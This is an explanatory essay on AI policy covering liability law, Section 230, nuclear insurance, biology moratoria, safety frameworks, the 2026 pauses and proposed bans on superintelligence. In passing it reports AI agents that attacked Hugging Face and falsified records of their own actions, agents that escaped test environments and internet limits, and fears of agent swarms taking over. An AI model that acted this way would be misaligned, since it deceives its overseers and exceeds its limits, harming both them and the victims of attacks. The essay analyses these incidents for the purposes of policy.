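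Self-declared facts are a harder problem, because even an honest auditor usually starts with the client's records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to falsify records of their own actions, so a developer could pass on false information without knowing it. An auditor would need logs that the agents could not alter and would have to rerun some tests on its own equipment. It should also avoid relying on the client's models to read the evidence, although Wijk and colleagues partly had to.

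The shortage of auditors may be less severe than it sounds, at least for the largest companies. If ten developers each needed two assessments a year, each taking ten specialists two months, the work would take 400 person-months, or about 33 people working full time. Continuous monitoring would require more people. The harder problem is probably finding 33 people who understand the most advanced models, have no stake in a developer and don't hope to work for one.

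If verifiers are scarce, the bill delays the requirement to hire one. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with capacity to take on the work. If no applicant proved competent and independent enough, the requirement would never take effect, and the only compulsory audit would be the yearly check on whether developers had kept their own promises.

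## Liability, immunity and insurance

A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even without audits. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House would rather rely on this incentive than on new rules, but experts doubt that American law covers AI agents that act on their own.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Immunity protects a firm from paying even if it was careless.

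American judges often decide what care is reasonable by comparing costs, using a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A firm is negligent if it went without a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a $2 million monitoring system would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%. The system would save an expected $4 million a year, so a developer that goes without it is negligent.

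Strict liability gives the developer the same reason to buy the system, since it would otherwise bear the $4 million itself. Strict liability and negligence have different effects when a court can't judge the precaution. A judge can find out whether a laboratory had monitoring, but would struggle to tell whether another year of safety research would have prevented an accident. A developer under strict liability has to consider the research anyway. It also has a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, whereas a developer under a negligence rule pays nothing as long as it runs each one carefully.

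Following common industry practice is not a complete defence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though tugs commonly lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They conclude that voluntary standards for AI already carry some legal force. A developer that isolated its agents badly could not excuse itself by showing that other laboratories did the same.

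### Harm larger than the firm

Suppose that a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected cost to society is

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million a year

If the developer has assets of $50 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

A precaution that halves the risk is worth $250 million a year to society but only $25 million to the developer, which can pay only a tenth of the damages, so the developer won't spend $100 million on it. If each doubling of the safety budget removes the same amount of risk, the developer will spend a tenth of what it should. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because the firm still can't pay more than it has.

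The incentive weakens further if victims may be unable to prove their case. If they have a 50% chance of winning, the developer's expected loss falls to $25 million. American courts also usually refuse negligence damages for a stranger's purely financial losses. If ten banks' fraud tools failed together, a shopkeeper who lost a day's sales would probably recover nothing from the developer, so ordinary liability does little about correlated failure.

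### Section 230 and the early internet

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet services from liability for what their users post. Congress was responding to two New York defamation cases. The first concerned a gossip newsletter that an outside firm produced and the online service CompuServe carried. A federal judge held in 1991 that CompuServe was like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know what it is selling. The second concerned Prodigy, a rival service that promoted itself as suitable for families, screened messages for offensive words and appointed people to delete posts. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a state judge held in 1995 that this moderation made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for its articles. The rulings meant that a service faced a greater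 risk of liability if it moderated posts than if it did not.

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to reverse this. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher of material that someone else provided, and a service may remove material in good faith without losing its protection. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply. The immunity fit the government's policy at the time of avoiding regulation of the internet. The Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce told agencies to let the private sector lead, and in 1998 Congress blocked new taxes on internet access.

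Courts read the immunity broadly. Kenneth Zeran received death threats after somebody posted his phone number on America Online in fake advertisements mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the company was immune even though he had told it about the posts.

This protection made it practical to run sites full of strangers' writing, such as Wikipedia, YouTube and review sites. Without it, a site with a million posts a day would face ten lawsuits a day if one post in 100,000 led to a lawsuit. But if the person who wrote a harmful post is anonymous or penniless, the victim has no remedy. In 2019, a man lost his case against the dating app Grindr, where his former partner had posted fake profiles of him that sent hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace.

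Courts have since allowed more claims about how a company designs its service. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car going over 100 miles an hour. In 2024 another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old was TikTok's own expression. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their services and awarded a young woman $6 million. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it makes similar claims more attractive to lawyers.

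### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress took nearly the opposite course with nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident might cause $7 billion in property damage, but insurers together could offer only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of that year required operators to carry insurance, added $500 million from the government and capped liability at the total of $560 million, 8% of the study's estimate. Congress later replaced the government's money with an industry pool, and in 2024 it extended the Act to 2065.

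| Layer | Amount in 2026 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for each site | $500 million | Insurers, through a joint body called American Nuclear Insurers |
| Industry pool | About $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from about 95 reactors | All reactor owners, after an accident |
| Losses above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Nobody automatically, though Congress has promised to consider compensation |

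Reactor owners would pay no more than about $25 million per reactor into the pool each year, so collecting the full sum would take about seven years. The insurance covers anyone who might be liable, including the maker of a faulty valve, so victims don't need to work out who was at fault. After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up the right to argue that they were careful. The first layer of insurance worked at Three Mile Island, where insurers paid evacuated families' living costs within days and eventually spent about $71 million.

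Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators would otherwise need more insurance. The economists Dubin and Rothwell estimated its value in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor a year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates vary widely because they depend on the probability of an accident that has never happened in the United States. Japan's government expects the Fukushima disaster to cost over 20 trillion yen, very roughly ten times what the American layers of coverage would provide.

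Supporters of the cap reply that a company's assets limit what it can pay anyway. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that a company bears more of the risk under compulsory insurance and a cap far above its assets than under unlimited liability. This is convincing for a small company that owns one reactor, because it could never have paid $16.3 billion. The cap is still a subsidy, since the public bears the losses above it and charges nothing for doing so.

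### Whether an answer is the developer's own speech

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and a model composes its own sentences. Cox and Wyden have both said they do not think the law protects generative AI. Developers can reply that the user wrote the prompt and other people wrote the training text. Their argument is strongest when a model reproduces a web page almost word for word and weakest when it invents an accusation. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* treats the question as unsettled.

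In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the judges rejected Google's argument that users can check the summaries themselves, and considered a summary to be "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". In May 2025, by contrast, a court in Georgia, USA, ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The outcomes probably differ partly because Google shows its summaries to people who have only asked for search results.

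A victim can avoid the question of speech by suing over a defective product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product and that her claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

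OpenAI disputes the same reasoning in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court had apparently not settled the matter by 25 November, when *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the company had asked it to dismiss the amended claims too.

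Section 230 is only a partial precedent for foundation models. Like a website, a developer can't check every sentence before a user reads it. But a developer has more influence over those sentences than a website does, because it chooses the training that makes some more likely than others. Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a narrower immunity. According to PYMNTS, it would protect developers only when licensed professionals use their products, and only if the developers publish a description of the model and its main design specifications. This is easier to defend than a general immunity, because a professional such as a doctor can catch a wrong dose and usually has insurance. The argument is weaker if doctors stop checking because the tool is nearly always right.

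### Proving who caused the harm

The patient harmed by the note-taker's tenfold dosing error has to show that the error would not have happened without somebody's fault, but the evidence is on the computers of the hospital, the software firm and the developer. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken afterwards, according to a summary of his paper in The Brighter Side of News. This gives a court a useful list of questions, but the court would still have to establish which stage caused the error.

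In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to address this gap. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty caused the AI's output. The Commission abandoned it in early 2025. A separate directive on product liability will close part of the gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use other laws.

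Another solution is joint and several liability, which lets the patient collect all the damages from any one of the responsible firms. Suppose that the damages are $10 million and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the software firm and 20% each to the developer and the hospital, but the software firm has only $1 million. If each firm owes only its own share, the patient receives $5 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect all $10 million from the developer, which then has to recover what it can from the others. A model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, adopts this rule. The rule makes victims much more certain of compensation, but it could make a rich developer pay for harm caused mainly by a small customer's mistake.

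Contracts can shift the cost back to the customer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the customer is a hospital, a patient who never signed the contract can still sue the provider, but the hospital may have to reimburse the provider. The Future of Life Institute's model law would void such terms.

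Liability is harder to assign for open-weight releases. The model law treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. People remove refusals from open-weight models so often that a developer could hardly call this unforeseeable, so it might remain liable for versions it has never seen. Existing law is more lenient. The Institute for Law & AI warned American senators that it would do too little to deter malicious misuse, partly because courts often treat a deliberate crime as the criminal's responsibility alone. Nuclear law provides a stricter precedent. Kierans and colleagues note that a nuclear operator with inadequate security remains liable for what outsiders do. But a reactor operator can guard its fuel, whereas a developer that publishes weights has chosen not to guard them. Applying the nuclear rule would therefore come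 close to banning the release of dangerous open-weight models, at least by developers with enough money to pay damages.

### When agents break into computers

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. It generally requires intentional access to a computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 Techdirt reported that a federal appeals court had ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under this law, but courts still have to decide which person that is.

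Other laws may apply more broadly. According to Dickinson Wright, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's hacking and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. At a panel in Washington, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that lawyers would pursue the company, not the model (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

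Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make such cases easier, and had passed none of them by the end of November 2026.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Developers, and users who substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Treats AI systems as products and allows claims for defective design, missing warnings and strict liability |
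| Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Much the same | Adds negligence claims and repeals Section 230 after two years |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Developers and operators of agents | Extends civil and criminal liability for hacking |
| CLAIM Act (October 2026 draft) | Developers | Makes it easier for third parties to sue over harm from agents |

Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* notes that the AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it passes even if the harm came earlier, which raises questions of fairness. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that victims usually have to prove that a safer design existed, but that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would drop this requirement if a design was "manifestly unreasonable".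 Representative Lori Trahan is the sponsor of the CLAIM Act, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

The AI Agent Accountability Act would address the problem of intent most directly. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and had reason to know that an agent could hack. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July 2026, so it could hardly have denied knowing this, and a case would have depended on its safeguards. The bill would also cover people who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage, but a court would have to decide whether the operators themselves must have been reckless.

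Senator Chris Murphy, one of the sponsors, wants executives to face prison. Keith's panelists warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind because its agent broke the law. The threat of prison would still partly solve the judgment-proof problem, because it can deter an executive even if the company could never pay for the damage.

### Insurance and near misses

Insurers are already moving to exclude some AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use such exclusions. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has offered insurers clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Insurance works best when losses are independent, as car crashes mostly are, but one faulty AI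 model could harm many customers at the same time. If it cost 10,000 customers $1 million each, their insurers would owe $10 billion.

Trout would require developers of the most capable models to carry insurance. These developers alone would be liable for events that cause, or could easily have caused, a catastrophe. Their liability would be strict but capped. He expects the developers that most underestimate the danger to grow fastest, because they spend the least on preventing it. Insurance premiums would make them pay for the risk every year, rather than face only an uncertain future loss.

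In the earlier example, $200 billion of cover would raise the developer's expected cost from $50 million to about $200 million a year, if the premium matched the risk. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. Even that much cover would be hard to find. After almost seventy years, American Nuclear Insurers offers $500 million per site, 1/400 of that amount. If eight developers formed an industry pool instead, each would owe $25 billion after a disaster. The shared liability would give them a strong reason to monitor each other, but it could bankrupt the smaller ones.

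Insurers might also make developers safer. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and the insurance company that the utilities own requires its members to join INPO, the industry's inspection body. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that nuclear insurers try hard to price the risk of each site, but that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. An insurer whose payout is capped at $500 million gains nothing from a precaution that would reduce a $500 billion disaster to a $100 billion one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which events count as an "AI incident" covered by a policy. Regulators have the same problem when they decide which incidents developers must report, but an insurer would save money by choosing a narrow definition.

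The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. In the example, the developer could not pay $450 billion of the possible harm, which is an expected cost of $450 million a year. If near misses happened in 10% of years, restoring the full incentive would require damages of

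$450 million / 0.1 = $4.5 billion

for each one. The developer could pay that, whereas it could not pay for the catastrophe.

A jury would have to guess how often a near miss becomes a disaster, though even a poor guess might come closer to the true cost than charging nothing. A limit set by the US Supreme Court is a bigger obstacle. The Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's actual damages would be constitutional. If a break-in cost its victim $2 million, the punitive award would normally be limited to $18 million, so Congress would probably have to create a separate penalty for anything larger. Damages of $4.5 billion would also discourage developers from looking for their own near misses, just as heavy fines for late incident reports would.

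## Self-regulation and pauses

A developer can slow down before an accident, whether or not a law requires it, while fines and damages come afterwards. A voluntary commitment is a promise about future conduct, such as testing whether each model can help with weapons. A voluntary pause stops work until the developer chooses to resume. A conditional halt, imposed by company policy or by statute, stops work until a stated condition is met. A legal ban forbids the activity with no condition for resuming it, so only the legislature can lift it.

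### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms, usually inside a bacterium that then copies the combined DNA. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues feared that it might make harmful bacteria resistant to antibiotics or put cancer-causing genes into harmless ones. As Aidinoff and Kaiser recount, the equipment fitted on a laboratory bench, so the work could be done in the middle of a city. In July the group published a letter in leading journals asking scientists to put off only certain experiments, and biologists seem to have respected the request.

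In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar. They recommended extending the moratorium temporarily and then matching precautions to the danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines graded containment in two ways. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory that followed good practice, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. Its middle level required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. For some experiments, scientists who used weaker bacteria could work at a lower level of physical containment. A few experiments, such as those with genes for the deadliest toxins, remained forbidden.

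NIH enforced the rules through its grants, which most biology departments could not afford to lose. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to copy the gene for rat insulin, still broke the rules by using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

The threat of losing a grant did not affect companies without one, such as the young biotechnology firm Genentech. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover private firms but passed none, so following the guidelines was voluntary for them.

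Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed this gap locally. On the evening the federal guidelines came out, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing on the experiments at Harvard and MIT. A review board then met twice a week through the autumn, knowing the city might ban the research completely if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The ordinance of February 1977 made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, and added inspections and a local biohazards committee. Biotechnology firms later clustered in Cambridge, so the extra rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

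Meanwhile, researchers tested whether their original fears were justified. In one experiment, the DNA of a mouse virus proved far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines several times starting in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only simple precautions.

### The gain-of-function pause

Biologists later paused some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

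After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue. Some of the 10 concerned MERS, which researchers were struggling to study without a virus adapted to mice.

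The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of risky proposals, which covered only a handful of projects in its first years. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a new suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to write another policy.

Both pauses held reasonably well because scientists who ignored them risked losing the grants that funded their laboratories. Biologists in the 1970s could use the time to test whether engineered bacteria survived and spread. But in the later dispute, biologists disagreed about whether the knowledge gained from a more dangerous virus was worth the risk of creating it, and three years of review did not settle that.

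### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The biologists' success seems to have depended on four conditions, which foundation models meet only in part.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Leading foundation models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Yes for the best models, no for altered open-weight ones |
| One main funder | Yes, in the United States | Yes, in the United States | No |
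| Cheap containment | Mostly | No, but the laboratories already existed | No |
| Modest commercial stakes | At first | Yes | No |

Self-regulation is easier because there are few leading developers, and their heads can all meet in one room and sometimes do. The lack of a main funder is a bigger obstacle, since private investors pay for most training and no grant office can stop it by withholding money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. He accepts that competition encourages recklessness, but concludes that the leading company should not decide how fast everyone develops the technology.

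Containment is also harder for AI than for biology. A biologist could often comply with containment rules by moving an experiment to another lab in the same building. OpenAI's agents left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and isolating agents more thoroughly makes them less useful.

An older episode had stakes closer to those of AI. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some refused. When American journals began to hold papers back, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed the silence, concluded that fission mattered, and pressed his government harder to act. Unlike Berg's group, AI developers also have a rival state that their restraint could alarm.

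### Safety frameworks

Since 2023, leading AI developers have put most of their self-regulation into safety frameworks. In a typical framework, the company lists dangerous capabilities, how it will test for them, and which safeguards a model with them needs, including protection against theft of the weights. If a model turns out to have such a capability before its safeguards are ready, the company has to decide whether to hold it back. If the company has promised to do so without exception, the framework amounts to a conditional halt; otherwise, it only commits the company to test its models and explain its decisions.

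In its first framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for this reason if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. This is more honest than a promise the company did not expect to keep, but the exception applies exactly when pausing would most weaken the company's competitive position. Three or four companies that are level with each other could each invoke it. The change also shows that a company's framework is much easier to rewrite than a statute.

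### The pauses of 2026

Developers nevertheless paused several times in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, six days before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. After an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access on 20 September, the company stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards, but it set no public test for this, so outsiders can't judge whether it restarted too early.

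On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a longer slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same disposition could take over much of the internet.

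He proposes to place outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, have companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and then seek agreement with other governments. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He thinks a delay of a year or two would be useful now because today's models misbehave in ways that people can study. This argument resembles the one for the 1974 moratorium and explains well what a delay would be for.

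Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected companies to withhold new abilities from the public rather than slow their research. Withholding them would do little about agents that escape during a developer's own tests. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Trump dismissed the slowdown and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

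On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. It is voluntary and does not require anyone to slow down. On 3 December officials and the companies set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to have its internal team and auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January. The deadlines make the accord easier to check, though a company that misses one faces no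 penalty.

Anthropic went further on its own. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November until at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models. During the delay it fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is good evidence that a pause can produce useful work, and also that the company had been training very capable models on systems with many security flaws.

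The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, argues for compulsory rules. Developers would assess risks before training a model and again before releasing it, and regulators could block either step. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

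Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He imagines that self-improving AI needs six more generations of models to reach a far higher level of ability. The total delay would then be

6 × 14 = 84 days

compared with 360 to 540 days under the rule Amodei wants for everyone. The 14-day wait does test whether a company can keep its own researchers away from a new model. As a speed limit it is very weak, since it would scarcely change the date at which a dangerous model arrived.

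Other critics doubt the company's intentions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who says that Anthropic has promoted just one federal bill, the draft it circulated in October, and that the draft contained none of the ideas in the essay. He promises to change his mind if the company supports a bill that includes them. That seems the right test, and the new Congress will probably offer a chance to apply it.

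### A race between two laboratories

Companies may sincerely want to slow down and still keep racing. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion over a year. They split it equally if both race or both pause, but if only one races, it takes $80 billion. A disaster would cost each laboratory $100 billion, and its probability is 2% if both pause, 10% if one races and 20% if both race. If both pause, each can expect $50 billion in revenue minus $2 billion in expected losses, or $48 billion. The table gives the expected result in billions of dollars for A and then for B.

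| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 48, 48 | 10, 70 |
| A races | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

A earns more by racing whether B pauses (70 instead of 48) or races (30 instead of 10). The same is true for B, so both race and earn 30, although each would earn 48 if both paused. The table does not include the public's losses, so the case for pausing is stronger for society than for either laboratory.

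Things change if each laboratory can see what the other is doing and respond. Suppose that B promises to pause but secretly races, that A finds out after a fraction f of the year and then races too, and that earnings accrue evenly. B receives

70f + 30(1 − f) = 30 + 40f

This exceeds 48 only if f is more than 0.45, or about five and a half months. B would gain nothing by cheating if an evaluator inside B noticed within a few weeks and A learned of it. But if early progress speeds up later progress, even a short secret sprint might give B a lasting lead, so the evaluator would have to notice much sooner.

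Sharing such information can create legal problems. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. A statute could resolve this by permitting agreements on safety and letting a regulator handle the information.

A law that requires everyone to pause can also change the payoffs directly. In the example, a penalty of more than $22 billion that was certain to be imposed would make pausing the better choice whatever the other laboratory did. If officials caught only half of the violators, the penalty would have to exceed $44 billion. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day comes to $3.65 billion a year, so a laboratory facing these stakes might treat it as a business expense, and officials would need to be able to stop the training.

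The result also depends on how much each laboratory thinks it would lose in a disaster. If a disaster cost each laboratory $400 billion instead of $100 billion, pausing would be better for A whatever B did. But a judgment-proof company would not bear the full loss, so racing may still be profitable for it even if its executives fear a catastrophe. Agreement is harder with more than two laboratories. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei considers self-regulation insufficient because one company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone.

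### Proposed bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going beyond pacing when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill combines a conditional halt with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The halt would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune them, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

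The ban covers artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in the autumn. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive the proposal in January.

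Representative Ro Khanna is planning a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) explains in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, which makes it a conditional halt. Crowell & Moring add that it would punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Khanna had not introduced it by mid-November.

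Critics object first to the definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. METR's finding suggests that current models meet the first criterion, and OpenAI's agents met the second in July. If meeting one criterion is enough, the objection is correct and the "future" ban would begin at once.

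Legislators could answer it by requiring several criteria together and having an agency specify tests. NIH's guidelines worked partly because they listed forbidden experiments that a biologist could recognise. Khanna's target is also somewhat easier to define, since investigators can examine how much of the work of building a model is still done by people. But AI already writes much of the code at leading laboratories, so Congress would have to set a threshold for AI's share of the work.

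Read literally, the conditional halt would stop a hospital supplier from fine-tuning a covered model for clinical notes, and might stop a developer from fixing a security flaw. A president or Congress could also prolong the halt indefinitely by leaving the new department short of staff.

Many opponents of a pause fear above all that rivals would gain. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that Beijing dismissed even Amodei's milder proposal as a "Cold War playbook", so China seems unlikely to show restraint in return without negotiation. Alberto considers China too far behind for pacing to endanger the American lead. If he is right, the United States can pause and stay ahead as long as the pause is shorter than its lead. Rivals who copy American models would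 also have less to copy during the pause. A permanent ban would outlast the lead, so it would need something like a treaty to stop other countries from going ahead.

The remaining objection is that delay has victims. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to bring many such cures forward. A pause of T years is worth its cost if

Δp × L > T × b

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss from a catastrophe and b is the benefit lost in each year of delay. If faster AI would save a million lives a year and a catastrophe would kill a billion people, a one-year pause has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Many people would accept those odds, but the pause only lowers the probability if researchers use the year to make AI safer. The benefits of existing models would continue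 in the meantime. Under a permanent ban, any cures that only a superintelligence could find would never arrive, so its supporters have to show that no safeguard could make such a system acceptable, or that a later Congress would lift the ban if one did.

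## Restricting access or strengthening defences

A government can use the time gained by a pause in two ways. It can try to restrict a dangerous ability to as few people as possible, or it can assume that the ability will spread and make networks, hospitals and laboratories harder to harm. Researchers call the first strategy nonproliferation, after the nuclear policy, and the second resilience. The two can conflict. For example, the staff who defend a hospital's network want a model that finds flaws in old software, but they might not have access to it under nonproliferation.

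The United States has previously tried to prevent the proliferation of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it.

### Encryption as a munition

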